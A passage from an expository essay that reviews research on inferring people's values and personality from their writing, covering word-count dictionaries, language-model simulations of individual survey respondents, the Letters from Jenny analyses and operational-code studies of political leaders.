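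Tradition had the highest correlation of any value in the English essays (0.31) but no correlation in the Chinese ones. Chen and Ye suggest that conservative values may mean something different in Chinese culture. They point out that a phrase such as "filial piety to parents" expresses both care for others and respect for custom, and a dictionary that lists each word under only one value can't represent both.

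Some of the failures may occur because people use few words related to those values. In the seven-memory study, the average student used 28 benevolence words but only 4 for security and 3 for conformity, and one word more or less changes such a small count a lot. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the students used only 5 universalism words on average, and universalism had one of the highest correlations in that study.

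Ponizovskiy and colleagues think that social pressure also affects which values people express in writing. People may hide a wish for power because others disapprove of it, and express benevolence because others expect it. In the essays they studied, the use of benevolence words correlated more strongly with valuing conformity than with valuing benevolence. On Facebook, it correlated with valuing conformity and tradition. If this also holds for letters, a reader may take the emigrant's warmth as a sign of love when it comes from his wish for approval.

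The New Zealand life stories don't show this pattern. In the seven-memory study, benevolence words correlated at 0.14 with benevolence scores and at 0.04 with conformity scores. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the audience may have contributed. Students were told to imagine a new friend with whom they could be completely honest, and few sons are that open when they write to their mothers.

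### Prompted and incidental writing

The same dictionary gave an average correlation of 0.16 for the English essays and 0.07 for Facebook updates, probably because the essay writers were told to discuss their values, while the Facebook users were writing about everyday matters such as birthdays and homework. Like the Facebook updates, most surviving records were written without instructions to discuss values.

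Asking people to write about their values doesn't always produce higher correlations, though. Chen and Ye also asked participants about their guiding principles, and the ten correlations between their writing and their questionnaire answers average only 0.07. The participants spent about five minutes on each text, and the translated word list may fit Chinese less well than the original fits English.

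It is also unclear how much a longer text helps. The students who described seven memories wrote four times as much as those who described two experiences, and the average correlation was higher (0.12 versus 0.07). But they were different students answering different questions, and the difference in correlation is small for groups of this size.

Word counts can also mislead because the same word can express opposite values. Ponizovskiy and colleagues found that US Republican Party manifestos contained more self-direction words than Democratic ones, although surveys link self-direction more with the left. They suggest that Republicans often use words such as "freedom" and "liberty" in their manifestos to defend an existing way of life, which is closer to tradition.

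Combining many kinds of words can improve the prediction. Ponizovskiy and colleagues report that Mukta and colleagues used a general-purpose dictionary to predict the questionnaire scores of 567 Facebook users and accounted for 13 to 21 percent of the variance, equivalent to correlations of 0.36 to 0.46. However, a formula that fits one group of people this well usually does worse on another, because some of the patterns it has picked up are due to chance.

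### How unreliable measures lower a correlation

Both the text score and the questionnaire contain noise, and noise in either makes the correlation between them smaller. A measure's *reliability* is the share of the variance in its scores that isn't noise. If the noise is random, it doesn't make the two scores rise and fall together, but it does spread each of them out, and a correlation compares the shared movement with the total spread. This gives a standard formula:

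observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the text score × reliability of the questionnaire)

In the seven-memory study, the questionnaire's reliability averaged 0.76 across the ten values, ranging from 0.50 for achievement to 0.85 for universalism. The reliability of the text score depends on how one estimates it. Ponizovskiy and colleagues scored 1,235 bloggers in two successive years and found that the two years' adjusted scores correlated at only 0.32 on average, ranging from 0.16 for power to 0.63 for tradition. Their other estimate, based on how much words for the same value occur together in the same texts, was 0.94.

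The essays' average correlation of 0.16 would imply a true correlation of about 0.32 if the reliability is 0.32, but only about 0.19 if it is 0.94. The higher reliability is probably misleading for this purpose, because words for one value occur together whenever a text stays on one subject. A month of posts about a wedding would look very consistent without showing what the writer usually cares about. The lower reliability may be too low, because some bloggers' values could have changed between the two years.

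Even the corrected figure of 0.32 leaves most of the differences between people unexplained. Some of the rest must come from lasting influences on what people write about, such as their jobs and their readers. These influences aren't random noise, so the formula doesn't remove them.

A biographer shouldn't use the full correction anyway. It estimates how well a perfectly reliable text score would do, but she has only the letters that exist, and the score they give is noisy. She can correct for the questionnaire's unreliability, because she wants to know the man's values, not how he would have answered on a particular day. Dividing the correlation of 0.16 by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability, 0.76, gives 0.18, which is worth about 0.02 bits by the conversion in the previous section. With one such score for each of two values, she would correctly pick the one that matters more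 to him about 56 percent of the time.

### Language models as readers

A language model can take account of whole sentences, so it might do better than a word list. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat for several weeks with Day, a companion chatbot that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Its instructions were to talk like a good friend and bring up new topics, and they did not mention values. The participants sent an average of 159 messages each. A language model then used each person's chats to predict their answers to a 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire that covers his nineteen narrower values.

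The predictions matched 30 percent of the answers exactly and came within one point on the six-point scale for 64 percent. Yun and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.58 at the aggregated level of values. This isn't comparable with the dictionary correlations, which measure how well a text score separates people on a single value. As with the profiles above, an aggregated correlation can be high largely because most people rank values in a similar order.

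The results for single values show that close predictions can be misleading. For the freedom to develop one's own ideas, 75 percent of predictions were within one point of the person's answer, but agreement was only 0.01 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The likely reason is that nearly everyone in the group rated this value highly. A model that always predicts a high rating would seldom be far off, but its predictions wouldn't distinguish people who value independence more from those who value it less. Agreement was best for humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41). It was poor for the security of society (0.08) and obeying rules (0.12), much as in the dictionary studies, but better for avoiding upsetting other people (0.37), which is also part of conformity.

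Some errors occurred because the model assumed that people didn't care about subjects they hadn't mentioned. One participant rated the stability of his country 5 out of 6, but the model predicted 2 because the subject had never come up. In another case, the model took a remark about a cheap but good kebab as evidence that the writer didn't care about wealth, although he had rated being wealthy 5 out of 6.

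Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, though of personality traits rather than values. The traits were the *Big Five* (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), which describe how someone typically behaves and feels. This may differ from what that person thinks is important. The researchers gave GPT-4, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B the Facebook posts of 125 people, averaging 867 words per person, and had each model fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would.

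The models also answered without seeing any posts, which helps show how much the posts contributed. On openness, GPT-4 was off by an average of 0.50 on a five-point scale with the posts, while Gemma and Llama were off by 0.47 without them. If openness scores are roughly bell-shaped, predicting the group's average for all 125 people would also give an average error of about 0.5. Posts did help in some cases, such as reducing Llama's error on agreeableness from 1.33 to 0.68, but there was no general improvement.

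The models were worst at describing unusual people. GPT-4's error on openness was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter. It seems to have described almost everyone as fairly open, which was roughly right for most of the group. This kind of error matters for biography because people who leave records worth studying are often unusual.

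Longer texts did not steadily reduce the error either. As GPT-4 received more of a person's posts, its predictions sometimes improved, sometimes got worse and sometimes hardly changed. This evidence is thin because it covers six people for GPT-4 and only one for the comparison of all four models. Di Cursi and colleagues also found that most of the models answered unreliably even when they received the person's true trait scores instead of posts. Some of the failure therefore comes from turning a known personality into questionnaire answers, and is weak evidence of how much information the posts contain.

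The two studies differ in too many ways to show whether models infer values better than traits. Day held a continuing conversation and could ask about new subjects, while the Facebook users wrote whatever they liked. The chat study had only 20 participants, mostly in their early twenties and recruited through personal and professional networks. It also didn't test how the model would answer without the chats. The four models in the Facebook study are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and Di Cursi and colleagues accept that newer ones may do better.

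### The case against the questionnaire

All these studies use the questionnaire as the standard, so a low correlation counts against the text. Boyd and colleagues argue that the questionnaire may be the poorer measure. People filling it in rate someone else's list of values, but many, if asked what guides them, would say something like "be a good mother".

One participant in the study by Boyd and colleagues wrote about treating people morally, earning money honestly and staying hopeful. On the questionnaire, this person scored highest on self-direction and hedonism, and by far the lowest on power. Boyd and colleagues say that these scores offer little insight into the person. This seems too harsh, since a strong preference for independence over power is informative, but the scores do leave out the honesty and hope that the participant wrote about.

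The researchers' main evidence concerns behaviour. They used software that finds words that tend to occur together, and extracted 16 themes from the essays about values and 27 behaviour themes from the essays about the past week. The values themes were related to 14 of the 27 behaviour themes, while the questionnaire scores were related to only 6. Correlations as weak as 0.1 counted as relationships, so some would arise by chance. But chance would produce only two or three for the values themes and one or two for the questionnaire, so it explains little of the difference.

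The comparison is still biased towards the essays about values, because the same people also described their behaviour in writing. A mother of three will probably mention her children when she writes about her values and again when she writes about her week. Another woman might value family just as much but have no children, and her essays would show no such link. The match between the two essays may therefore reflect circumstances as much as values. Boyd and colleagues found that people's answers to separate questions about recent behaviour agreed closely with their essays. This suggests that the accounts of the week were probably accurate, but it doesn't remove the effect of circumstances.

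Participants in the chat study found other faults in the questionnaire. When they compared two unlabelled charts, one based on their own answers and one on the model's predictions, 5 of the 20 thought the model's chart represented them better. One of them realised that she had misread some of the questions. Another, who was Korean, said that Koreans tend to choose answers in the middle of the scale.

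People can also be too ready to accept a machine's account of them. The man who had rated his country's stability 5 out of 6 read the model's explanation that he never thought about it, and said, "Wait, this one is really true." His agreement doesn't show whether he had overrated the value at first or had been persuaded by a fluent explanation to give up something he believed.

The strongest evidence that the questionnaire is accurate comes from people who know the respondent well. Close acquaintances could reproduce what is distinctive about a respondent's answers with a correlation of 0.66, which would be hard to explain if the answers were mostly careless or self-flattering. An acquaintance may partly be repeating what the respondent says about himself, including his illusions. Even so, the same comparison gave only 0.10 to 0.20 for word counts, so flaws in the questionnaire probably don't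 explain most of the gap.

A record of what people did would be a fairer test of the two measures, because it comes from neither their essays nor their ratings. Fischer and colleagues note that few studies have compared value ratings with recorded behaviour. Ponizovskiy and colleagues suggest linking texts to purchases, location data or attendance at events.

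## Tests of AI simulations against the people they simulate

Researchers can also give a language model someone's record, ask it to answer new questions as that person would, and compare its answers with the person's own. Some publicity already treats the accuracy of these simulations as settled. MIT Technology Review, quoted in the blog post *Personality* (2024), wrote that a replica based on a two-hour interview can "embody your values and preferences with stunning accuracy".

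### Two hours of interview

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours, following a script that sociologists had written for another project and adding follow-up questions of its own. The script covered life story, family, work, health and views on public issues. The participants spoke an average of 6,491 words. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model, GPT-4o, and told it to imitate the person. The participants answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances, and answered them again two weeks later.

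The simulations chose the same answer as the real person 68.85 percent of the time. The participants repeated their own answers 81.25 percent of the time. Dividing one figure by the other gives the result that made the study famous:

68.85 ÷ 81.25 = 0.85

The division allows for people who change their answers, since no simulation could be expected to match an answer the person wouldn't repeat. But the ratio doesn't show how accurately someone could guess the answers without knowing anything about the person. In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues removed 27 questions that the interview had asked in nearly the same words, switched to the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, and reported the plain percentages for the other 150 questions. The last column below divides each percentage by 79.5.

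| Basis of the prediction | Same answer as the person | Ratio to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 0.75 |
| Age, gender, race and politics | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| The interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| The interview and the survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
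| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 |

Giving everyone the most common answer already earns a ratio of 0.75, so a fairer measure is how much a simulation improves on that baseline. People's own consistency is 20.2 points above the baseline. Simulations based on the interview close 10.1 points of that gap, or half, and those based on the interview and survey answers together close two thirds. This is a substantial gain, though a ratio of 0.92 makes it look larger.

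When the researchers deleted a random 80 percent of each transcript, leaving about 1,300 words, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. When they replaced the transcript with a list of the facts in it, accuracy was 68.7 percent, so the model relied mostly on what people said and hardly at all on their phrasing.

That result may not apply to a biographer with only a few letters, because the transcripts were replies to 99 scripted questions and an average of 82 follow-ups, and few letter writers have faced anything similar. The paragraphs that participants wrote about themselves are closer to an ordinary record, but they were barely more useful for predicting participants' answers than guessing the most common answer.

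### Why the average answer scores well

The *item mean* is the average answer that people give to one question. The invented answers below, on a scale from 0 to 10, show how it can predict answers better than a simulation that has more information about each person.

| How important is it to... | Anna | Bert | Clara | Item mean | Simulated Anna, Bert and Clara |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| help your family? | 10 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8, 7, 6 |
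| follow rules? | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6, 8, 7 |
| be rich? | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5, 3, 4 |

Predicting the item mean for everybody gives an average error of only 0.67 points. These predictions also correlate at 0.95 or more with each person's three answers, because everyone puts family first and wealth last. The simulation is off by 2 points on every answer, but it correctly shows that Anna cares more about wealth and less about rules than Bert does. Predicting the item mean misses these differences because it gives all three people the same priorities.

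*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) tests whether real simulations beat the item mean, using four public datasets and predictions from other researchers' models. Twin-2K-500 contains 2,058 people's answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. The digital-twin megastudy, by Peng and colleagues, used those answers to predict what people from the same pool would say in 19 new studies. The other two datasets are the American National Election Studies, a political survey, and SocSci210, which collects 210 social science experiments.

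| Dataset | Accuracy of the model (0–100) | Accuracy of the item mean (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.65 | 75.56 |
| Digital-twin megastudy | 75.80 | 76.91 |
| Election survey | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| SocSci210 | 71.36 | 73.30 |

The item mean performed best in all four, although Ahn and colleagues calculated it only from other people's answers. In Twin-2K-500, people matched their own earlier answers with an accuracy of 81.63. The model reached 89 percent of that figure, and the item mean reached 93 percent.

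Ahn and colleagues found 52 studies that applied simulations of this kind and supported their use. Only six compared the predictions with each person's answers to several questions, and none of those six reported how accurately the average answer to each question would have predicted the same answers.

### How much of an answer anyone could predict

To measure *individual fidelity*, the degree to which a simulation reproduces how one person's answers differ from the average, Ahn and colleagues subtracted the item mean from every answer and every prediction. What remains of a person's answer is their *deviation*. Part of it is *stable signal*, which recurs when they answer the question again, and the rest is noise:

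answer = item mean + stable signal + noise

Twin-2K-500 makes it possible to separate the two, because the participants answered some questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. If the noise on one occasion is unrelated to the noise on the other, the two deviations have only the stable signal in common. The correlation between them then equals the stable share of the variance:

correlation = variance of stable signal ÷ (variance of stable signal + variance of noise) = 0.612

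So 61.2 percent of the variance in people's deviations is stable and 38.8 percent is noise. Nobody can predict the noise, so the most that any prediction could explain is 61.2 percent, the *retest ceiling*. The next table compares this ceiling with how much of the variance various predictions explain. The figure for people's own earlier answers is the square of 0.612.

| Basis of the prediction | Share of the variance in deviations explained |
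|---|---|
| The item mean | 0% |
| A language model with the person's record | 5.28% |
| A regression on the same records, trained on other people's answers to the question | 15.35% |
| The person's own answer about four weeks earlier | about 37% |
| Perfect knowledge of the stable signal | 61.2% |

Noise is therefore a poor excuse for the model. It explained less than a tenth of what was stable.

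The stable signal also has two parts. Some people give high answers to almost every question, and this general tendency accounts for 6.4 of the 61.2 points. The other 54.8 points are specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. The model recovered about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the question-specific part. The question-specific part matters more for studying values, because centring the scores on Schwartz's questionnaire removes the general tendency.

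More detailed descriptions of the person helped a little. In the megastudy, the model explained 0.10 percent of the variance in deviations with no information about the person, 2.19 percent with demographic facts, and 4.44 percent with the full record. Several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better with the full record.

In the megastudy, *fine-tuning*, which continues a model's training on examples of human answers, raised the spread of the simulated answers from 63 to 93 percent of the human spread. But the question-specific signal that the model recovered fell from 4.31 points to 1.71, so the added variation did not help match answers to the right people. In Twin-2K-500, this signal fell from 5.67 points to 0.52.

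Park and colleagues had much better results from fine-tuning. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on their participants' answers and tested it on people left out of the training. Its accuracy rose from 69.0 to 75.2 percent, higher than that of Claude Opus 5.5 with the same interviews and survey answers. Fine-tuning probably worked better here than in the megastudy because the training included other people's answers to the test questions, while the megastudy used new questions in its test. SocSci210 shows the same contrast within one dataset, where a fine-tuned model explained 7.57 percent of the variance in studies included in its training and 0.73 percent in studies that were not.

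### Missing from the record, or present and unused

A simulation may do badly because the record doesn't contain the information it needs, in which case only more evidence about the person would help. It may also do badly because the model fails to use information in the record that a better model could use.

The regression in the table above shows that the records contained a good deal of useful information that the model didn't use. A *ridge regression* is a formula that predicts an answer by adding up many recorded facts, each with its own weight. Ahn and colleagues set the weights for each question using most of the participants and then predicted the answers of the rest. With the same records that the model had, the formula explained about a quarter of the stable signal, nearly three times as much as the model did.

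The comparison isn't quite even, and Ahn and colleagues present the regression as a reference point rather than a competitor. Both methods had the same record, but the regression had a better forward model because it had learned from many other people how facts in the records go with answers to that particular question. The language model had to guess the connection from general knowledge. Nobody could train such a regression for a Saxon farmhand of 1850, because there are no questionnaire answers from his neighbours.

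The regression left another 46 points of stable signal unexplained. Some of this signal may be in the records in a form that a weighted sum can't capture, and the rest is missing from them. The 15.35 percent is therefore a minimum for what the records contain.

Park and colleagues looked for missing information directly. For 200 participants, they had a model read the whole interview and mark whether it stated or implied the person's answer to each survey question. It stated 10.5 percent of the answers and implied another 31 percent. Coverage was much better for facts about people's lives than for their moral views:

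| Type of question | Interview states or implies the answer | Agreement of the interview simulation | Agreement of people with themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and behaviour | 70% | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Political attitudes and votes | 26% | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Social and moral attitudes | 24% | 0.27 | 0.62 |

In their interviews, participants stated outright only 1 percent of their survey answers about social and moral attitudes. Even two hours of questions about someone's life can leave most of their moral opinions unspoken, which fits the finding by Atari and colleagues that people rarely talk about right and wrong. When the researchers added the participants' other survey answers, agreement on social and moral attitudes rose from 0.27 to 0.40, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, so the interviews had lacked useful information. But Qwen improved after fine-tuning that added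 no new facts about the people in the test, which shows that models also fail to use some of the information they are given.

Neither result shows how accurate a simulation based on letters or diaries would be. The records in Twin-2K-500 consist mostly of survey answers, which cover the same topics for everyone, whether or not a person would have raised them. Someone writing freely can avoid a subject for decades, and usually has a reader to please. Free writing may also reveal things that questionnaires don't cover. Di Cursi and colleagues found that giving models people's Facebook posts did not generally improve predictions of personality.

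### How attitudes hang together

Someone's values show partly in how their opinions combine. A simulation can give each answer as often as real people do and still produce combinations of opinions that nobody holds. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) tested for this in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* by comparing complete sets of answers to 100 questions. They found the distance within which 95 percent of real people had a simulated match, then divided it by the equivalent distance when real people were matched with other real people. A result of 1 means that the simulated group resembles the real one as closely as another sample of real people would.

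On the American part of the World Values Survey, six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28, where lower is better. A program that picked each answer at random, in the proportions found among real people, scored 1.16, even though its invented respondents had no coherent views. A statistical model that also copied how pairs of answers go together scored 1.04. Both had an advantage, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people they used for the test. The language models were given only a few demographic facts and up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers. Stronger models and longer reasoning brought some scores close to or below the random program's, but never below the statistical model's.

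Simulations go wrong partly because they make people too consistent. Park and colleagues calculated how strongly attitudes correlate with political ideology. The average correlation was 0.26 among the participants, 0.57 in simulations based on demographic facts and 0.38 in those based on interviews and surveys. A simulated conservative holds conservative views on nearly everything, while many real conservatives depart from the pattern on some issues. A biographer who relied on such a simulation of the emigrant might conclude that his views were more consistent than they were.

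In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) gave two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, written descriptions of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents from 28 countries. Each description explicitly included the respondent's values, as measured by Schwartz's portraits. The models then answered 15 questions about attitudes on each respondent's behalf.

The facts in the descriptions explained 19.2 percent of the variance in the real answers, so the best prediction from them would correlate with those answers at √0.192, or 0.44. The models' predictions correlated at 0.28 and 0.26, which corresponds to 8 and 7 percent of the variance, less than half of what the facts could explain. The 81 percent that the facts didn't explain was either noise or due to something the descriptions didn't contain.

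So even someone who knew the emigrant's values would often be wrong about his opinions. The models behaved as if values determined opinions far more than they do. The descriptions produced variation in the models' answers equal to 62 percent of the variance in the real answers with Gemini and 47 percent with GPT-5-mini. Suchecki and Florès call this *over-determination*. Values accounted for about a third of the predictable variation in real people's answers, but more than half in Gemini's and about seven tenths in GPT-5-mini's. Asking the models again didn't restore the missing individual differences, because repeated answers varied only 12 percent as much as the part of people's answers that the descriptions left unexplained.

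### What the simulations do well

The item mean has an unfair advantage in these comparisons because it can only be calculated after other people have been asked the question, whereas a language model can answer a new one. In the megastudy, the model's average answers correlated at 0.77 with the real averages. That may be enough for a researcher who wants to try out a questionnaire or get a first idea of public opinion. Suchecki and Florès support uses of this kind and comparisons between broad groups, but say their results don't support treating simulations as twins of individuals.

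The best results for simulating individuals come from Park and colleagues. Their simulations based on both interviews and survey answers were as accurate as a program trained on each question with data from about 840 other participants. Simulations based on the interview alone were about as accurate as a program trained on 200. When a simulation's answer differed from the one predicted from the person's age, gender, race and politics, the simulation matched the person's real answer about 60 percent of the time, and the demographic prediction matched it about 25 percent of the time.

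The interview simulations also captured differences between people much better than the megastudy's simulations did. On questions with ordered answers, their average within-question correlation with participants' answers was 0.57, compared with about 0.2 in the megastudy. Participants' own answers correlated at 0.76 when they were retested. The results of the two studies aren't strictly comparable, because Park and colleagues used a formula that usually gives higher correlations, and their survey covers facts as well as opinions. But they also had a newer model and two hours of open conversation, so the weak results in the four datasets may not show the limit of what a model can learn about a person.

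Simulations can also partly predict the outcomes of experiments. The participants took part in five experiments, four of which had clear effects. The simulations with interviews and surveys got the direction of all four effects right but exaggerated their size, typically by a factor of about five. A researcher who used the interview simulations to plan those four experiments would recruit between 3 and 20 people per group, but detecting the real effects requires between 21 and 145.

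Errors about individuals can cancel out in an average over a thousand people. They don't cancel in a portrait of one.

### What a claim of fidelity has to show

Suppose a company builds a persona from a novelist's posts and interviews and claims it is faithful to her. To test that claim, the company would need to use the same method on many people who can check the answers. With only her answers, the company couldn't tell whether the method distinguishes her from anyone else.

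A test of AI personas should report how much more accurately they predict people's answers than a guess of the average answer to each question, or of the most common answer if the questions have no scale. An accuracy of 90 percent would be no improvement if guessing the average answer scored 92 percent.

It should then give the correlation between predicted and real answers within each question, which gives no credit for predicting the average for everyone. A further check is to compare each person's predictions with somebody else's answers. When Ahn and colleagues did this 10,000 times with the megastudy, the explained variance fell from 4.44 percent to at most 0.036 percent. The model's predictions therefore contained some real information about the individuals, though not much.

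People also have to answer the questions twice, to show how much was predictable. Dividing the persona's accuracy by the person's own consistency gives a ratio, such as 0.85, that is hard to interpret because it can exceed 1. If a man answers yes 80 percent of the time and no otherwise, two of his answers will agree 68 percent of the time. A persona that always answers yes for him will be right 80 percent of the time, for a ratio of 1.18. The stable share of the variance avoids this problem. The interval between the two sets of answers also matters, since after two weeks people may remember what they said before. Park and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.81 between their participants' two sets of answers, while earlier research that followed people for years had put the reliability of the same questions at 0.73. Values are supposed to last, so a persona meant to capture them should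 be tested over the longer interval.

Accuracy should be measured separately for answers where a person differs from most others, because a good average can hide failure there. The results of Park and colleagues allow a rough estimate. They compared participants with a simulation given no information about them, and the participants' answers differed from its answers about 43 percent of the time. Simulations given interviews and surveys differed from it 36 percent of the time and were right in 67 percent of those cases, or 24 percent of all answers. They therefore reproduced a little over half of people's unusual answers, compared with a little over a quarter for simulations given only demographic facts.

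The hardest test is a situation that the record doesn't cover. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI clones of people, points out that the 85 percent figure covers only questionnaires and set tasks. It doesn't show whether a person's friends would mistake the simulation for the person in conversation. Park and colleagues included five games played for real money, but the interviews gave some basis for predicting a participant's choice in only 5.5 percent of cases. Apart from simulations trained on other participants' choices, none came closer to people's choices than the average choice did. In one game, participants decided how much money to give to another person who could do nothing in return. The interview simulations' amounts correlated with the real amounts at 0.13, compared with 0.45 for people's own choices two weeks later. The emigrant's gift that his family could never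 trace to him would be a similar kind of choice.

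## Studies of authors who were never asked

Dead writers can't fill in a questionnaire, and heads of state seldom agree to. Researchers who study such people have to check what they infer against something else, such as other readers' opinions, private recordings or the writer's reputation. These checks are more useful the more independent they are of the text. If the emigrant boasts in his letters about his generosity, a neighbour who has read them and calls him generous adds very little evidence. His bank's record of the money he gave away would add a lot, because it could have shown that he gave nothing.

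### Letters from Jenny

From 1926 until her death, a woman wrote about 300 letters to a young couple. The American psychologist Gordon Allport published a selection of them in 1965 as *Letters from Jenny*, calling the woman Jenny and the couple Glenn and Isabel. According to a chronology from Le Moyne College, she wrote the letters between the ages of 58 and 70, and Allport used them for years in a seminar on personality before publishing the selection.

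Allport asked 36 readers to describe Jenny's main traits. They used 198 different terms, and he sorted nearly all of these into eight groups. In the 1960s Paige, another psychologist, tried a method that relied less on judgement. A computer program assigned Jenny's words to categories, and a *factor analysis* then found which categories tended to rise and fall together from letter to letter. Paige still had to decide what to call each set of categories. Allport matched the two descriptions roughly as follows:

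| What the readers saw | What the factor analysis found |
|---|---|
| Quarrelsome and suspicious; aggressive | Aggression |
| Self-centred, in the sense of possessive | Possessiveness |
| Self-centred, in the sense of self-pitying | Martyrdom |
| Sentimental | Need for affiliation; need for family acceptance |
| Independent | Need for autonomy |
| Artistic | Enjoyment of sights, sounds and other sensations |
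| Dramatic | No factor, but many words of overstatement |
| Cynical and morbid | No counterpart |
| No counterpart | Sexuality |

Gorman and Zhu (2017), in *Modern Text Mining of Gordon Allport's Classic Study*, reanalyzed Jenny's letters with newer software. They replicated the findings of Paige and Baldwin, who had published a statistical analysis of Jenny in 1942, and also detected new themes and changes over time.

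The results are so consistent that Jenny's aggression is unlikely to be one reader's imagination or an accident of one program. But the readers and programs all used the same letters to the same couple. If Jenny was pleasant to her landlady and saved her complaints for Glenn and Isabel, all 36 readers and the software would still find her quarrelsome. Her son, whom she often criticised in the letters, might have described her differently.

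Judges can agree with each other more closely than their ratings match the truth. In a hypothetical study of many letter writers, how quarrelsome each writer seems on paper is the sum of how quarrelsome they really are and a distortion that depends on whom they are writing to, each with a variance of 1. Each judge then adds a separate error with a variance of 2. Two judges' ratings would correlate at 0.5 with each other, and also at 0.5 with the truth. With panels of 36 judges, the average ratings of two panels would correlate at 0.97 with each other, but only at 0.70 with the truth. Averaging more ratings reduces the judges' separate errors but not the distortion, which is in the letters they all read.

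### Leaders in public and in private

Political scientists and intelligence agencies also study people who won't take a test. One of their methods, *operational code analysis*, began with studies of the Bolsheviks and now uses software. According to the security magazine War on the Rocks, the software sorts a leader's statements about other actors and about his own approach into hostile ones, such as threats, and cooperative ones, such as promises. The totals indicate how he describes international relations, and analysts assume that his description reflects his actual views, at least to some extent.

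To test that assumption, researchers need to know what a leader said when he didn't expect the public to hear it. President John F. Kennedy had a taping system in the White House. *The Operational Code of John F. Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Marfleet, 2000) compared his well-known public statements with then newly available private material and found evidence of "initial private belligerence". *When Public Statements Reveal Private Beliefs* (Renshon, 2009) also studied Kennedy and found that the beliefs he expressed in public and in private were broadly alike. Both findings can be true, because a leader's general outlook may be the same in public and in private even if he hides what he is considering during a crisis.

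Saddam Hussein left a far larger record of private speech than most leaders. He had his meetings recorded so that he could hold his ministers to their promises, and American forces found thousands of the recordings after invading Iraq in 2003. Software has scored 330,000 words of his public speech on international affairs and 58,000 words of his private speech. It measured how hostile he thought other actors were, how hostile his own approach was, how much control he believed he had over events, and how often he used qualifying words such as "possibly" instead of words of certainty such as "absolutely". These four measures were scored separately for the United States, Iran, Israel and his speech as a whole, which gives sixteen comparisons between his public and private speech.

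His public and private scores were on the same side of the average for world leaders in 13 of the 16 comparisons, and they were within one standard deviation of each other in 13 of the 16. If his private scores were unrelated to his public ones, chance would still produce about eight matches on either test, so the agreement is real but weaker than it sounds. The comparisons also overlap, because the scores for his speech as a whole include what he said about the three countries.

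Saddam took a hostile view of the world both in public and in private. The main difference was that he qualified his statements more in private. He also made Iraq's approach to the United States sound less aggressive in public than he did when planning it, and he claimed more influence over Israel than he privately thought he had.

These recordings are a more independent check than a second reading of the speeches would be, but Saddam was talking to subordinates and may have wanted to impress or frighten them. The measures also concern beliefs more than values. A ruler who sees enemies everywhere would use the same hostile verbs whether he prized his country's safety or his own power.

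A further problem with public speeches is that the speaker may not have written them. Schafer and Crichlow (2000), in *Bill Clinton's operational code*, compared President Clinton's prepared speeches with his spontaneous remarks and concluded that the spontaneous remarks were the better source, particularly for measuring his personal predispositions. *Winning words*, which discusses how to measure differences between political candidates, also prefers spontaneous speech from a range of settings, such as interviews and debates, to final drafts. A president approves what his speechwriters give him, so a prepared speech is better evidence of what he was willing to say than of what he would have said unaided.

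Schafer and Crichlow compared two samples of Clinton's public words and showed that the choice of source changes the result. But a measure that responds more to events is not necessarily closer to what Clinton privately thought.

Old family letters can have ghostwriters too. An emigrant who found writing difficult might have dictated to a friend, who added the pious phrases at the beginning and end. Even where the words are his own, he may be candid about some subjects and not others. Saddam's public speeches were a fair guide to whom he regarded as an enemy, and an emigrant's letters might be as good a guide to what he thought of his employer, even if he was much less open about why he sent money home.

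### Recognising a writer

Computers are good at working out who wrote something. *Project Hyperion Part I*, a 2026 set of experiments by the blogger philosophybear on how much of a person is preserved in their writing, reports a test of LUAR, a program that describes a person's writing style with 512 numbers. Given new text by one of 100,000 Reddit users, LUAR ranked the right person among its top eight matches 65 percent of the time. Picking eight people at random would include the right one less than 0.01 percent of the time.

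Narrowing 100,000 people down to eight takes 13.6 bits of information. That is more than half of the 21.8 bits needed to single out one ranking of Schwartz's ten values, but it may include nothing about values. For example, always putting two spaces after a full stop makes a writer easier to recognise but doesn't show what they value. philosophybear compares this kind of information to a fingerprint, which identifies a person almost perfectly and reveals nothing about their character.

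Language models can sometimes identify who wrote a text. An early version of GPT-4 was 92 percent confident that a comment of about 300 words came from Gwern Branwen, a prolific online essayist, and it was right. Once a model has recognised a famous writer, it can describe his opinions using other text by and about him in its training data. Such a description is weak evidence of what the model could infer from 300 words by an unknown writer.

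Models can also infer facts about people they have never come across. GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, read an average of 300 words from each of a set of dating profiles from 2012 and guessed the writer's gender correctly about 86 percent of the time. It also did much better than guessing from population averages on education and ethnicity, but no better on age or sexual orientation. The correct answers came from what people had entered on the dating site, which is a reasonable standard for gender or education but doesn't cover what they valued.

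### What Reddit posts give away

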